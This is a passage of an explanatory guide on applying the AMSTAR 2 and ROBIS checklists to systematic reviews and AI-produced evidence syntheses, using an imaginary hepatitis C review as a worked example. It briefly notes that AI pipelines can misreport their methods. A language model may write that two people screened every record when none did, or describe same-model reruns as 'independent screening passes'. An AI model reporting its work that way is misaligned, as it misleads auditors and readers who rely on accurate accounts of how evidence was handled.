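# AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS as checklists for auditing AI-produced evidence syntheses

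## Systematic reviews, AI-produced syntheses and what an audit asks

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS are checklists for judging systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that meets stated criteria on a question, judge how trustworthy each one is, and combine them by methods they have set out in writing. Medicine relies heavily on these reviews for treatment guidelines, drug licensing and insurance coverage, and Cochrane, the largest organisation that produces them, publishes a long handbook on how to do the work. AMSTAR 2 covers how well the researchers conducted a review, while ROBIS covers how likely it is that the review's procedure distorted its findings.

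AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS date from the 2010s, when people did nearly all the work of a systematic review by hand. An AI system can now do most of the searching, selecting, extracting and writing. The resulting AI-produced synthesis is a text that answers a question from a body of studies, and someone has to decide whether to trust it. It often has the format of a systematic review, but sometimes very little of the review procedure was followed.

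### The steps of a review

*ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the tool, gives the sample question of whether triple antiviral therapy with pegylated interferon works better than dual therapy in adults with chronic hepatitis C. Newer drugs have since replaced both treatments, but the question still works as an example. The team described here, which sets out to answer it, is imaginary, as are all its figures.

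1. Question. The team splits the question into four parts, known by the initials PICO: the population (adults with chronic hepatitis C), the intervention (triple therapy), the comparator (dual therapy) and the outcome. The outcome here is a sustained virologic response, which means that blood tests still find no virus a set number of weeks after treatment ends.
2. Protocol. Before it starts, the team publishes a dated plan that fixes which trials count and how it will analyse them. The reason, as Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, explain, is that these judgements should not depend on what the studies found. A reviewer who already knows that one small trial disappointed could otherwise set a minimum trial size that happens to shut it out.
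3. Search. The team looks in several databases, using everyday words as well as each database's own index terms, then in registers of trials and in the reference lists of older reviews. It does not limit itself to English or to published work. The search returns 3,000 records.
4. Selection. Two people, working separately, read the titles and abstracts and then the full text of whatever looks promising. Twelve trials qualify. The team keeps a list of the near misses, with reasons.
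5. Extraction. Two people copy out of each trial report how many patients it had and how many of them cleared the virus.
6. Appraisal. The team judges each trial for flaws. Did chance alone decide who got which treatment? What happened to the patients who dropped out?
7. Synthesis. The team combines the twelve results, in numbers if the trials are similar enough and in words if they are not.
8. Conclusion. The team writes what the evidence amounts to and how sure anyone should be of it.

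The numerical version of step 7 is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from two or more studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes most methods as variations on a weighted average, Σ(Y × W) / ΣW, where Y is a study's estimated effect and W is the study's weight. The most common weight is one divided by the square of the study's standard error, so large, precise studies count for more.

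Suppose that ten of the twelve hepatitis trials each find that triple therapy clears the virus in 24 more patients per hundred, and that the other two find no difference. If we weight the trials equally for simplicity, the pooled estimate is 20 more patients per hundred.

Results that differ like this are an example of heterogeneity, the variation between studies. Cochrane's training slides, *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022), divide it into clinical, methodological and statistical kinds. The two odd trials may have enrolled patients whom earlier treatment had failed. If so, a single average would leave out what a doctor most needs to know, which is that the treatment may work differently in those patients.

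Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results are not published. If nobody had published the two null trials, the pooled answer would rise from 20 to 24 in a hundred, and the ten remaining papers would give the reader no reason to suspect a problem. In another set of training slides, Cochrane (2021) uses the wider term non-reporting bias, which also covers a published trial that leaves out some of its results, and warns that such gaps may make an estimate too high or too low.

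### Four things that are easy to confuse

Lasserson and colleagues divide threats to a review into those that come from the included studies and those that come from how the team ran the review. People often confuse both with quality and reporting.

| Term | What it concerns | In the hepatitis example |
|---|---|---|
| Study-level risk of bias | The chance that flaws in a primary study distort that study's result | A trial does not count the patients who gave up triple therapy because of side effects |
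| Review-level bias | Distortion from how the review found, selected, combined or interpreted studies | The team searches only English-language journals and misses the two null trials |
| Methodological quality | How well the team conducted the review, whether or not its flaws changed the findings | One person screens all 3,000 records alone, and finds the twelve trials anyway |
| Reporting completeness | How fully the review describes what the team did | The paper leaves out who screened the records |

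The first two rows can differ. Whiting and colleagues state that a review can be at low risk of bias even if every study in it is at high risk, provided that its authors assessed those flaws properly and accounted for them in the conclusions.

If all twelve hepatitis trials counted only the patients who finished the course, and more people quit triple therapy than dual, every trial overstates the benefit of triple therapy. Two teams find all twelve trials and calculate that triple therapy cures 20 more patients in every hundred. The first team notes the problem in each trial and concludes that this advantage is probably too large and might be much too large. Its review can be rated at low risk of bias. The second team concludes simply that triple therapy cures 20 more patients in every hundred. Its review is at high risk of bias, although the two documents may differ by only a few sentences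 in the discussion.

A rating of "low risk of bias" means that the review gives a fair account of the evidence, which may itself be poor. It does not mean that the treatment works or that the pooled estimate is right. Anyone who commissions an audit should understand this from the start, because the rating is easy to misread. A review can also misrepresent good evidence, for example when a careless team looks for twelve excellent trials and finds only the ten with favourable results.

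The last two rows matter more for AI than they did for people. The standard for reporting is PRISMA, a list of 27 items that a review's write-up should contain. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), who describe an automated review system in *PARIS*, point out that only a report can comply with PRISMA, not a tool, and they call their own system only "PRISMA-guided". When human authors write that two people screened every record independently, the sentence is usually decent evidence that two people did, since a co-author could expose a lie. A language model trained on thousands of papers containing that sentence can produce it whether or not it is true.

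### What an AI-produced synthesis looks like in 2026

The simplest AI-produced synthesis is a literature review that a chatbot writes from a single prompt. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, found that such reviews look well written and well informed at first glance, but closer reading reveals gaps and biases.

"Deep research" tools go a step further and run their own searches before they write. According to *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), these tools search and summarise the literature but keep no record of which studies they excluded or where an extracted figure came from. This is a serious problem for auditors. If a deep research report on hepatitis C cites nine of the twelve relevant trials, nobody can tell from the report whether the tool rejected the other three for a reason or never saw them. ReviewPilot tries to fix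 this for the middle steps of a review by attaching a reason to each screening decision and a source to each extracted value.

The most automated systems follow the steps of a systematic review from question to manuscript. They divide the job among "agents", language models that each have a narrow role and some tools, and leave the statistics to ordinary software. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a pipeline where a planning agent writes the protocol and a search agent turns it into a database query. Further agents and statistical modules then extract results, run the meta-analysis, check for publication bias and write the report. The system stores its intermediate decisions so that people can inspect them afterwards. *LUMEN* (2026) uses eleven agents and searches four databases. Two models from different companies score each title and abstract, and a third settles disagreements, favouring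 inclusion.

Lin and Yeh (2026) describe *meta-pipe*, a ten-stage pipeline for clinical meta-analyses that stops at five points for a human decision, including on the eligibility criteria and the interpretation of the results. PARIS, Cruz and colleagues' system, has three such stops and is meant for reviews that map a field.

A pipeline can include all the right steps and still perform some of them poorly. By default, meta-pipe searches PubMed and Scopus but not Embase or Cochrane's own register of trials, and it covers only literature in English. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that this falls short of what Cochrane requires. They also describe "two independent screening passes", but these come from the same model run twice. They explain that comparing the passes measures only how stable the model's decisions are and does not replace two independent reviewers. A write-up that kept the phrase but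 omitted the explanation would make the screening sound faultless. The human checkpoints are also worth checking, since Cruz and colleagues audited two runs of PARIS and found checkpoint decisions that were unrecorded or delegated.

There is still little evidence that these pipelines produce sound reviews. Lin and Yeh report no validation data. Only an internal reviewer agent has judged the output of PARIS, and the system's makers say this is not evidence of manuscript quality. LUMEN has slightly more support. Cruz and colleagues cite its directional agreement with published meta-analyses on 13 outcomes, which is encouraging but a weak test for a review meant to estimate the size of an effect. They find the strongest evidence for automation in clinical systems compared with human reference standards, but two of the three they name, TrialMind and otto-SR, automate particular stages and do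 not produce the finished paper.

The material available to an auditor therefore depends on the kind of synthesis. A chatbot's review provides only the text, while a good pipeline may also provide a protocol, a search string, a log of exclusions and a table of extracted values, which is sometimes more than a human team publishes.

### The two audit questions

Auditing any of these texts means checking whether relevant evidence is missing and whether the included evidence is presented with a slant.

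Lasserson and colleagues say that a review process can generate bias when it fails to identify "an unbiased (and preferably complete) set of studies", which puts avoiding bias ahead of completeness. If an AI system misses two of the twelve hepatitis trials at random, the estimate becomes somewhat less precise. If it misses the two null trials because they appeared in obscure journals or were never published, the answer moves from 20 to 24. No later step can correct this, because the agents that write the synthesis don't have the records that the search missed. An account of which studies are missing and what they found is therefore a stronger finding than a count of them.

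A synthesis can be slanted without enthusiastic adjectives. The second hepatitis team used none, but it slanted its synthesis by dropping a caveat. A synthesis may also give three paragraphs to the trials that agree with its conclusion and half a line to those that do not, or report benefits in numbers and side effects only in general terms.

In practice the two problems occur together, as a comparison by Lahlou and colleagues illustrates. They started from 280 papers on how food systems change, a subject they know well. A language model wrote one review from papers it had selected itself and another, with the same prompt, from papers the researchers had selected. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. Although nobody had asked for either orientation, the first review was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, while the second, whose sources included more work from outside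 the dominant Western research community, was critical and attentive to power.

The comparison shows that the choice of papers can slant a review without affecting its wording. A rater checking for loaded language would probably have found the first review the more balanced of the two. The comparison can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it was qualitative and covered one topic, and the judges had also made one of the selections.

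The obvious way to answer both questions is to repeat the review and compare the results, but hardly anyone can do this. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, say that a full review often takes more than two years after its protocol is published. Lin and Yeh cite about 1,100 person-hours for a traditional review and 61 for the most efficient workflow on record, while they project $15 to $30 in model fees for a small review by their own pipeline. Nobody will pay for weeks of expert labour to check a document that cost so little to produce. Close reading doesn't solve the problem either because, as Lahlou and colleagues observe, judging a review well takes prior knowledge of the field, which readers hope to get from the review itself. A checklist could help if it can replace the question "what is missing?", which only an expert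 can answer, with questions about procedure that a careful outsider can answer from the document and its logs. ROBIS's developers, however, expected its users to need expertise in both the subject and review methods.

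## Rating a review with AMSTAR 2

AMSTAR 2 ("A MeaSurement Tool to Assess systematic Reviews") is a list of 16 questions about how a team carried out a systematic review. A rater answers the questions from the published paper and its supplements, then uses the answers to rate confidence in the review at one of four levels. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) designed the tool for reviews of healthcare interventions. They did not intend it for several other kinds of review, including reviews of diagnostic tests and scoping reviews, which map a field. The mapping reviews that PARIS produces are therefore outside its scope.

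### How the tool grew out of AMSTAR

Shea, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007) describe the original AMSTAR in *Development of AMSTAR*. They started with 37 questions, most of them from two older checklists, and two raters applied all 37 to 151 reviews. A factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers tend to vary together, then sorted the questions into 11 groups. A panel of 11 experts met for a day to choose one question for each group. Raters could answer "yes", "no", "can't answer" or "not applicable".

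The original AMSTAR was meant to let health professionals and policy makers check a review quickly without advanced training in epidemiology. By 2017, however, almost half of published reviews included non-randomised studies, in which something other than chance decides who gets the treatment, and AMSTAR had no item on the biases of such studies. For AMSTAR 2, Shea and colleagues kept ten of the original topics, split two of them into two items each and added four new items, for a total of 16.

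Burda, Holmer and Norris (2016), in *Limitations of A Measurement Tool to Assess Systematic Reviews (AMSTAR)*, also criticised the original tool, arguing that its items dealt largely with reporting and risk of bias, although its stated purpose was to measure methodological quality. They wanted it to include an item on whether reviewers had used an explicit method to judge how far to trust the whole body of evidence on each outcome. AMSTAR 2 still has no such item, so it only indirectly covers the last step of the hepatitis review, where the team says how sure readers should be of the findings.

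### How to answer an item

Every item can be answered "yes" or "no". Five also allow "partial yes", for a review that meets part of the standard, and three have a box for reviews without a meta-analysis. Shea and colleagues removed "can't answer" and "not applicable" because they think every item matters in a modern review.

If the review gives no information on an item, the rater answers "no". Suppose two people on the hepatitis team screened all 3,000 records, but the paper never mentions it. The team gets the same "no" on item 5 as if one person had screened alone. A "no" can therefore mean that the authors skipped a step or that they forgot to report it, and the rater can't tell which from the paper alone. Writing to the authors is sometimes worthwhile, because Shea and colleagues accept that new information can show that the original answer was wrong.

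The table lists the items in the order a rater would work through them, with where the answers usually appear. An asterisk marks the seven critical items, which count for more in the overall rating.

| Item | What the rater checks | Where to look | "Partial yes" available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and inclusion criteria contain all four parts of PICO | Introduction, eligibility criteria | No |
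| 2* | The team fixed its methods in advance | Methods, registered protocol | Yes |
| 3 | The authors explain their choice of study designs | Eligibility criteria | No |
| 4* | The search was comprehensive | Methods, appendix with search strings | Yes |
| 5 | Two people selected the studies | Methods | No |
| 6 | Two people extracted the data | Methods | No |
| 7* | The authors list the excluded studies, with reasons | Supplement | Yes |
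| 8 | The authors describe the included studies in enough detail | Table of study characteristics | Yes |
| 9* | The team assessed each study's risk of bias properly | Methods, risk-of-bias table | Yes |
| 10 | The authors report who funded the included studies | Table of study characteristics | No |
| 11* | The methods of the meta-analysis were appropriate | Statistical methods, results | No |
| 12 | The team tested how biased studies affect the pooled result | Sensitivity analyses | No |
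| 13* | The authors considered bias when interpreting the results | Discussion, conclusions | No |
| 14 | The authors explain any heterogeneity | Results, discussion | No |
| 15* | The team investigated publication bias | Results, discussion | No |
| 16 | The authors report their own funding and conflicts of interest | Statement at the end of the paper | No |

### Planning, searching and selecting: items 1 to 7

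Item 1 is usually quick. The rater looks for the four parts of PICO. A time frame for follow-up is recommended but optional.

Item 2, on the protocol, is critical. For "partial yes", the authors must state that they had a written plan containing the review question, a search strategy, the inclusion criteria and a method for assessing risk of bias. For "yes", they must also have registered the plan, specified in it how they would combine the studies and investigate heterogeneity, and justified any departures from it. The online checklist on the AMSTAR website omits the requirement to justify departures and prints the one on heterogeneity twice, apparently by mistake. The omitted requirement appears in *AMSTAR2-NNR*, a version adapted for the Nordic countries' nutrition recommendations.

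Shea and colleagues regard a systematic review as observational research, so they expect the team to settle its methods before starting. They also want independent verification that the protocol existed, such as a dated entry in a public register; a statement in the methods section is not enough. De Santis and colleagues (2023), six experienced users who went through the tool item by item, add that the rater needs to see the protocol itself. They also recommend deciding beforehand how to handle a protocol registered shortly before the finished review was submitted, since it may do nothing to prevent bias.

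For item 3, the authors must explain why they included only randomised trials, only non-randomised studies, or both. The hepatitis team could say that randomised trials are the fairest way to compare two drug regimens. The choice matters more in a review of side effects, because trials alone may provide incomplete evidence. De Santis and colleagues would let a rater infer the explanation from the authors' stated reasons for doing the review.

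Item 4, on the search, is also critical. "Partial yes" requires at least two relevant databases, published keywords or a search strategy, and a justification for any restriction, such as searching only for papers in English. "Yes" requires all of the following as well:

- a check of the included studies' reference lists
- a search of trial registers
- advice from experts in the field
- a search for grey literature (unpublished reports, theses and the like) where relevant
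- a search date within 24 months of the review's completion

The hepatitis team did well on most of this. But if it never consulted an outside expert, it may still get only a "partial yes", depending on whether the rater counts a team member as the expert.

A rater can answer item 4 without knowing any of the hepatitis trials, but a "yes" describes only the effort that went into the search. A thorough search that missed the two null trials would still get a "yes".

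Under items 5 and 6 respectively, two people should independently select the studies and two should agree on the data to extract. Either item can also be rated "yes" if two people work on a sample, agree at least 80% of the time, and leave the rest to one of them. The old AMSTAR covered both tasks in one item. Shea and colleagues separated them partly because extraction is harder for non-randomised studies, where one paper may report several versions of the same effect, each adjusted for different factors, and somebody has to choose among them.

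Item 7, on excluded studies, is the critical item that is easiest to overlook. A review earns "partial yes" if it lists all the potentially relevant studies that the team read in full and then rejected, and "yes" if it also gives a reason for each rejection. Many papers give only totals, such as "41 articles excluded", which is not enough for either rating.

Shea and colleagues warn that without the list, excluded studies may remain invisible and nobody can tell what difference their exclusion made. If the hepatitis team had rejected the two null trials for being too small, a reader with the list could look them up, see that both found no benefit and ask whether the size limit was in the protocol.

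### Describing and appraising the studies: items 8 to 10

To get "partial yes" on item 8, a review must describe the populations, interventions, comparators, outcomes and research designs of its included studies. "Yes" requires more detail, including doses, the setting and the length of follow-up. The form does not specify how much detail is enough, and De Santis and colleagues recommend that a team of raters agree on this first.

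Item 9 is critical because a review team can't allow for flaws it didn't look for. For randomised trials, "partial yes" means the team checked whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next treatment assignment, and whether patients and assessors knew who was getting which treatment. The second check is unnecessary for objective outcomes such as death. "Yes" means the team also checked whether the allocation was truly random and whether the trialists had picked their reported result from several measurements or analyses.

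The item has a separate list for non-randomised studies. A "partial yes" requires checks for selection bias and for confounding, which occurs when patients on the two treatments differ in some way that itself affects the outcome. A "yes" also requires checks on how the researchers measured treatments and outcomes, and on selective reporting. Shea and colleagues say that judging this part of the item can require advice from specialists in both methods and subject matter.

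The four points on the list for trials don't include missing patients. In the hepatitis example, the trials counted only the patients who finished the course. A review team could overlook this flaw in all twelve trials and still get "yes" on item 9. A rater who knows that dropout is a problem in the field should add it to the item before starting.

Item 10 is about who paid for the included studies. Shea and colleagues added it because industry-funded studies sometimes favour the sponsor's product, and this influence may not show up as a flaw in design. A review gets "yes" if it reports the studies' funding sources, or if it reports that the reviewers looked for this information and the studies did not give it.

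### Combining and interpreting the results: items 11 to 16

Item 11 is critical and requires the most statistical knowledge of the 16 items. For randomised trials, the authors must justify combining the results, use an appropriate weighted method that allows for heterogeneity, and investigate its causes. For non-randomised studies, they should combine estimates that the original researchers adjusted for confounding, or explain why they could not. A review that contains both kinds of study should report a separate summary for each.

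Trials and observational studies are summarized separately because a large observational study can outweigh all the trials in a pooled estimate. Suppose each of the twelve hepatitis trials has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With the usual weight of one divided by the squared standard error, each trial weighs 1/25, or 0.04, and all twelve together weigh 0.48. A study of insurance records with a standard error of half a point weighs 1/0.25, or 4. Suppose also that the trials find 20 extra cures per hundred, while the insurance records show 35 because doctors gave triple therapy to healthier patients. The pooled estimate is then (0.48 × 20 + 4 × 35) / 4.48, or about 33, which looks very precise but comes mostly from the biased study.

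Item 11 does not apply if a review has no meta-analysis. Shea and colleagues caution that raters should then pay attention to which studies the review's authors emphasize in their written summary, since those studies may be weak.

Items 12 and 13 both concern how the review team used its risk-of-bias judgements. For item 12, the rater checks whether the team tested how the pooled result changes without the weak studies, if the studies vary in quality. For item 13, which is critical, the rater checks whether the team discussed how bias may have affected the results. A review that includes only trials at low risk of bias gets "yes" on both.

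The two imaginary teams worked from the same flawed trials. The team that warned that its estimate was probably too high gets "yes" on item 13, and the team that reported the figure without comment gets "no". Item 12 is hard to rate for both teams because all twelve trials share the flaw, so there are no better trials to compare them with. De Santis and colleagues list this as a case that raters should agree on how to handle in advance.

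A review satisfies item 14 if its results show no significant heterogeneity, or if the authors investigated the sources of the heterogeneity and discussed what it means. The hepatitis team could satisfy the item by reporting that the two null trials had enrolled patients for whom earlier treatment had failed.

Item 15, on publication bias, is critical when the review includes a meta-analysis. The authors must run a statistical test or draw a graph, and discuss how likely the bias is and how much it could affect the results. The usual graph is a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. The results of small studies scatter more widely than those of large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. A gap on one side suggests that some small studies with disappointing results are missing.

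Shea and colleagues say a funnel plot needs at least ten studies. They also warn that the tests are insensitive, so a negative result does not rule out publication bias. If nobody had published the two null hepatitis trials, the remaining ten would all show a benefit of 24, and the plot would look symmetrical. The team could run the test, discuss the result sensibly, get "yes" on item 15 and still overestimate the benefit.

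Item 16 covers the reviewers' own conflicts of interest. Reviewers can satisfy it by declaring that they have none, or by describing their funding and how they managed any conflicts. Raters who tried out the tool noticed that reviewers often disclosed conflicts without explaining how they had managed them, which strictly should be rated "no".

### From 16 answers to one rating

To get an overall rating, the rater counts flaws in the critical items and weaknesses in the other nine separately.

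| Rating | Critical flaws | Non-critical weaknesses | Meaning, according to Shea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one | The review accurately and fully summarises the available studies |
| Moderate | None | More than one | The review may accurately summarise the studies it included |
| Low | One | Any number | The review may not be accurate and complete |
| Critically low | More than one | Any number | Readers should not rely on the review for an accurate and complete summary |

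Under this rule, a review can do well on most items and still get the lowest rating. Suppose a hepatitis review gets "yes" on 14 of the 16 items, including those on its search and statistics, but it had no protocol (item 2) and doesn't list the studies it excluded (item 7). Both items are critical, so the review has two critical flaws and is rated critically low.

Another hepatitis review gets only ten "yes" answers. It does not explain its choice of study designs. A single person selected the studies and extracted the data. The trial descriptions lack detail, and the paper reports neither who funded the trials nor whether the reviewers had conflicts of interest. None of these six weaknesses (items 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 16) is critical, so the review is rated moderate.

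The first result is easier to accept when the two flaws are considered together. Without a protocol, the team could have set its minimum trial size after seeing which trials had disappointing results, and readers couldn't detect this without a list of excluded studies. The other 14 answers would be the same whether or not it happened. The second review was careless in several places, but readers can at least see what the team planned and which studies it left out.

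The rule may still be too harsh on an honest team that did not publish its list. De Santis and colleagues report that researchers who rated 81 reviews found that these two items were responsible for most of the critically low ratings, and questioned whether the omissions deserved such a severe verdict. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how wrong a review is, but it has less force if the aim is to decide whether a stranger can check the review, which is closer to an auditor's task.

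Shea and colleagues call the scheme advisory. Several non-critical weaknesses may justify lowering a review from moderate to low, but the rule does not specify how many. The second hepatitis review has six, so some raters would lower it and others would not.

The more serious omission is that the rule does not cover "partial yes". Suppose a review gets "partial yes" on the protocol and the search and "yes" on everything else. *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* (2026), an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews), counted only a "no" on a critical item as a critical flaw, and by that convention the rating is high. If a rater treats each "partial yes" as a flaw, the rating is critically low. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (2024), two raters counted two "partial yes" answers as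 one "yes", which presumably leaves one critical item unmet and makes the rating low. An overall rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the rater states which convention applies. De Santis and colleagues also report that ratings from AMSTAR's online calculator do not always match the published rule, so working the rating out by hand is safer.

### Why the developers reject a total score

An AMSTAR 2 rating should not be a total of the "yes" answers. Many people scored the original AMSTAR that way, and its website made it easy. *What are the effects of teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)*, an updated overview of reviews, says its earlier version rated reviews with 8 to 11 points as high quality, 4 to 7 as medium and 3 or fewer as low.

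Shea and colleagues strongly advise against adding the item ratings into a total score because a total can hide a critical weakness. A conflict-of-interest statement would count as much as a comprehensive search, so good documentation could offset a search that missed evidence.

*From Evidence to Insight* (2025), an umbrella review of research on computational thinking, still gave one point for "yes" and half a point for "partial yes", and set the threshold for high quality at 80% of the available points. If we apply that threshold to all 16 items, the hepatitis review with no protocol and no list of exclusions scores 14 out of 16, or 88%, and counts as high quality, while AMSTAR 2's own rule puts it in the lowest category. The review with six non-critical weaknesses scores only 63%, although AMSTAR 2's rule rates it higher. Anyone who reads that a review "scored well on AMSTAR 2" should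 check how the raters calculated the score.

### Choosing the critical items in advance

The seven critical items are a suggestion, and raters may drop some or add others. Shea and colleagues give several examples. If a research group pools its own members' trials, it already knows which trials exist, so the search, the list of exclusions and publication bias may not be critical. The items on risk of bias may matter less in a review confined to high-quality randomised trials. In a review of harms, leaving out non-randomised studies could be a critical flaw, so raters might add item 3 to the critical items.

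They recommend settling the list of critical items before the appraisal begins. As with a review protocol, the reason is that a rater who has already read a review and liked it could decide that the one item it failed was not so important. Changing a single item on the list can greatly change the rating. *Extended reality interventions for health and procedural anxiety* (2026), an overview of reviews, omits item 13 from its list of critical items. The hepatitis review that reported a benefit of 20 without mentioning its flawed trials fails that item. If it is otherwise faultless, it rates low on the standard list but high with item 13 removed, because the failure then counts as a single non-critical weakness.

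Some ways of changing the list of critical items are better than others. For *Aetiological Understanding of Fibromyalgia, Irritable Bowel Syndrome, Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, an umbrella review that applied the new rating rule to the 11 items of the old AMSTAR, three researchers chose the critical items independently and then resolved their differences, which at least kept one person's preferences from deciding the list. *Digital Devices Use and Sleep in Adolescents* (2025) replaced item 7, on excluded studies, with item 8, on descriptions of the included ones, which the researchers considered more important for judging quality. For an audit of completeness this is a bad exchange, because a detailed description of nine trials gives the reader no information about three others that the team rejected.

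The Nordic version is a more thorough adaptation. AMSTAR2-NNR has 14 items, six of them critical. The list of excluded studies is no longer critical, and "partial yes" counts as "yes". A full "yes" for the search no longer requires trial registers, expert advice or grey literature. This fits the project's handbook, *The Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2022* (Arnesen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), which makes searching the grey literature optional because the quality of such sources is uncertain. The handbook still requires the project's reviewers to list every paper they reject after reading it in full, with at least one reason, even though this list is no longer a critical item in the tool.

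The Nordic version also has different thresholds. A review can have up to two non-critical weaknesses and still be rated high. A review with one critical flaw is rated low if it has at most two non-critical weaknesses, and critically low if it has more. The table shows how the two versions rate some imaginary reviews that are sound in every other respect.

| What is wrong with the review | AMSTAR 2 | AMSTAR2-NNR |
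|---|---|---|
| No protocol and no list of excluded studies | Critically low | Low |
| The six non-critical weaknesses described above | Moderate | Moderate |
| One person selected the studies and extracted the data | Moderate | High |
| No protocol, one person selected the studies and extracted the data, and the paper omits the studies' funding | Low | Critically low |

The Nordic version is more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, so a "low" from one version isn't equivalent to a "low" from the other. Its easier requirements don't guarantee good ratings. *Vitamin A*, a background paper for the Nordic recommendations, applied it to six reviews and rated all of them low or critically low.

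Someone who plans to audit many syntheses on similar questions could reasonably make their own version of the AMSTAR 2 rating scheme if they write down which items are critical, how they will treat "partial yes" and what the thresholds are before reading any of the syntheses. They should also publish these choices with the ratings.

### How well tested the tool is

Shea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate AMSTAR 2 extensively, but argue that much of it rests on earlier work. Ten of its topics come from the original AMSTAR, and a modified version of that tool had performed well when compared with the overall judgements of an expert panel. The more detailed questions on risk of bias draw on established Cochrane instruments. They see no need to validate the new item on study designs, because they consider it obvious that authors should justify including designs that are more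 prone to bias.

This is a fair defence of the individual items. Three pairs of raters also tried the tool, and agreement was moderate or better on most items. The defence is weaker for the overall rating, which was new in 2017. The expert panel used its judgement to choose the seven critical items and to draw the line between one critical flaw and two. The 2017 paper contains no test of whether highly rated reviews reach more accurate conclusions than low-rated ones. For an auditor, the individual answers are therefore more useful than the overall label. A client can act on "no list of excluded studies" by asking for the list, but may read "critically low" as a degree of error that nobody has measured.

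## Rating a review with ROBIS, and choosing between the two tools

A rater uses ROBIS (Risk of Bias in Systematic Reviews) to judge whether the way a team ran its review could have distorted the findings. In phase 1, which is optional, the rater checks that the review addresses the right question. In phase 2, the rater looks for possible sources of bias in the review process, and in phase 3, the rater decides whether the team allowed for them in its conclusions.

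Whiting and colleagues started with Cochrane's 80 standards for conducting a review, judged 46 relevant to bias and drafted a ROBIS question for each. They also examined 40 older appraisal tools and revised their drafts over three rounds of comments from up to 29 experts. Beverley Shea and Barnaby Reeves, the first two names on the AMSTAR 2 paper, also worked on ROBIS. The final version has 24 questions, 21 about the review process and three about the conclusions. It covers reviews of diagnosis, prognosis and the causes of disease, whereas AMSTAR 2 covers only reviews of interventions.

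### Relevance, answers and levels of concern

In phase 1 the rater writes out the PICO parts of their own question and of the review's, then compares the two. Suppose a guideline panel wants to know whether triple therapy works in patients whose earlier treatment failed. The hepatitis review covers all adults with the disease, so the populations only partly match. The review may be free of bias and still be of limited use to the panel. A rater assessing a review for its own sake has no question to compare it with and skips this phase.

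Phase 2 consists of signalling questions that flag possible sources of bias, grouped into four domains. The rater takes the domains in order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a rater can't judge a search without knowing what the team was looking for. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information", and "yes" is always the good answer. "Probably yes" suits a paper that reports that several people screened the records but doesn't say they worked independently.

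"No information" is for papers that give too little detail to judge. If the hepatitis paper never mentions who screened the records, an AMSTAR 2 rater has to answer "no", while a ROBIS rater can record that the answer is unknown.

The rater then decides how concerned to be about the domain as a whole. If every answer is "yes" or "probably yes", the concern is low. If any answer is "no" or "probably no", bias is possible, and the rater has to decide whether it is serious enough to rate the concern as high. If the paper gives too little information to judge, the concern is unclear.

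There is no formula for this step. In the tool's user guide, Whiting and colleagues rate a real review of ultrasound measurements in pregnancy. They give it one "no information" and one "probably no" in the synthesis domain, but still rate the concern as low because the review dealt well with heterogeneity and with bias in the studies. Another rater could reasonably have disagreed, so the rater also writes down the evidence behind each judgement.

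### Eligibility criteria and the search: domains 1 and 2

The tables below contain ratings for the hepatitis review from the first of the two imaginary teams, which warned that its estimate was probably too high. The ratings are based on the assumption that the paper describes everything the team did.

| Question | What the rater asks | Answer for the hepatitis review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Did the team keep to objectives and criteria that it had set in advance? | Yes, they match the dated protocol |
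| 1.2 | Do the criteria suit the review question? | Yes |
| 1.3 | Are the criteria unambiguous? | Yes, they specify the diagnosis and the doses |
| 1.4 | Are any limits on study characteristics, such as size or design, appropriate? | Yes, the only limit is to randomised trials |
| 1.5 | Are any limits on sources, such as language or publication status, appropriate? | Yes, there are none |
| 2.1 | Did the team search a suitable range of databases and other sources? | Yes, including trial registers |
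| 2.2 | Did the team use other methods besides database searches? | Yes, it checked reference lists |
| 2.3 | Were the search terms likely to find as many eligible studies as possible? | Yes, they include everyday words and index terms |
| 2.4 | Are any limits on the search by date, format or language appropriate? | Yes, there are none |
| 2.5 | Did the team guard against errors in selecting studies? | Yes, two people worked separately |

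Both domains are of low concern. Without a protocol, the review would have done worse on question 1.1. The usual answer is then "probably no", unless the rater has reason to believe that the team set its criteria in advance. But Whiting and colleagues do not always follow this rule. In one of their examples, they answer "no information" for a review of endoscopic ultrasound for early rectal cancer that shows no evidence of advance planning. A group of raters should agree before starting on which answer to use in such cases.

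Question 1.5 covers limits in the eligibility criteria, such as searching in every language and then discarding the papers in Chinese, while 2.4 covers limits in the search itself, such as setting the database to return only papers in English. Whiting and colleagues consider limits on the language or format of the search "rarely (if ever) appropriate", so the answer to 2.4 is usually "no" whatever the stated reason. AMSTAR 2 is more lenient, since a search with a justified language limit can still earn "partial yes" on item 4.

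The user guide includes a real review of antiviral drugs for hepatitis C. The reviewers searched several databases, trial registers and lists of research grants, and at least two people assessed the studies. However, the reviewers excluded articles that were not in English, did not report their search terms and mentioned no methods beyond searching. Whiting and colleagues rate the concern as high, mainly because the language limit probably made the review miss relevant studies.

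Question 2.3 is hard for a rater from outside the field to answer. A search for "breast cancer" alone would miss papers that refer to mammary tumours or ductal carcinoma, and a rater has to know these terms to notice that the search left them out. Whiting and colleagues expect raters to need some subject knowledge for questions 1.2 and 1.3 too.

### Data, appraisal and synthesis: domains 3 and 4

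| Question | What the rater asks | Answer for the hepatitis review |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Did the team guard against errors in extracting data? | Yes, two people did it |
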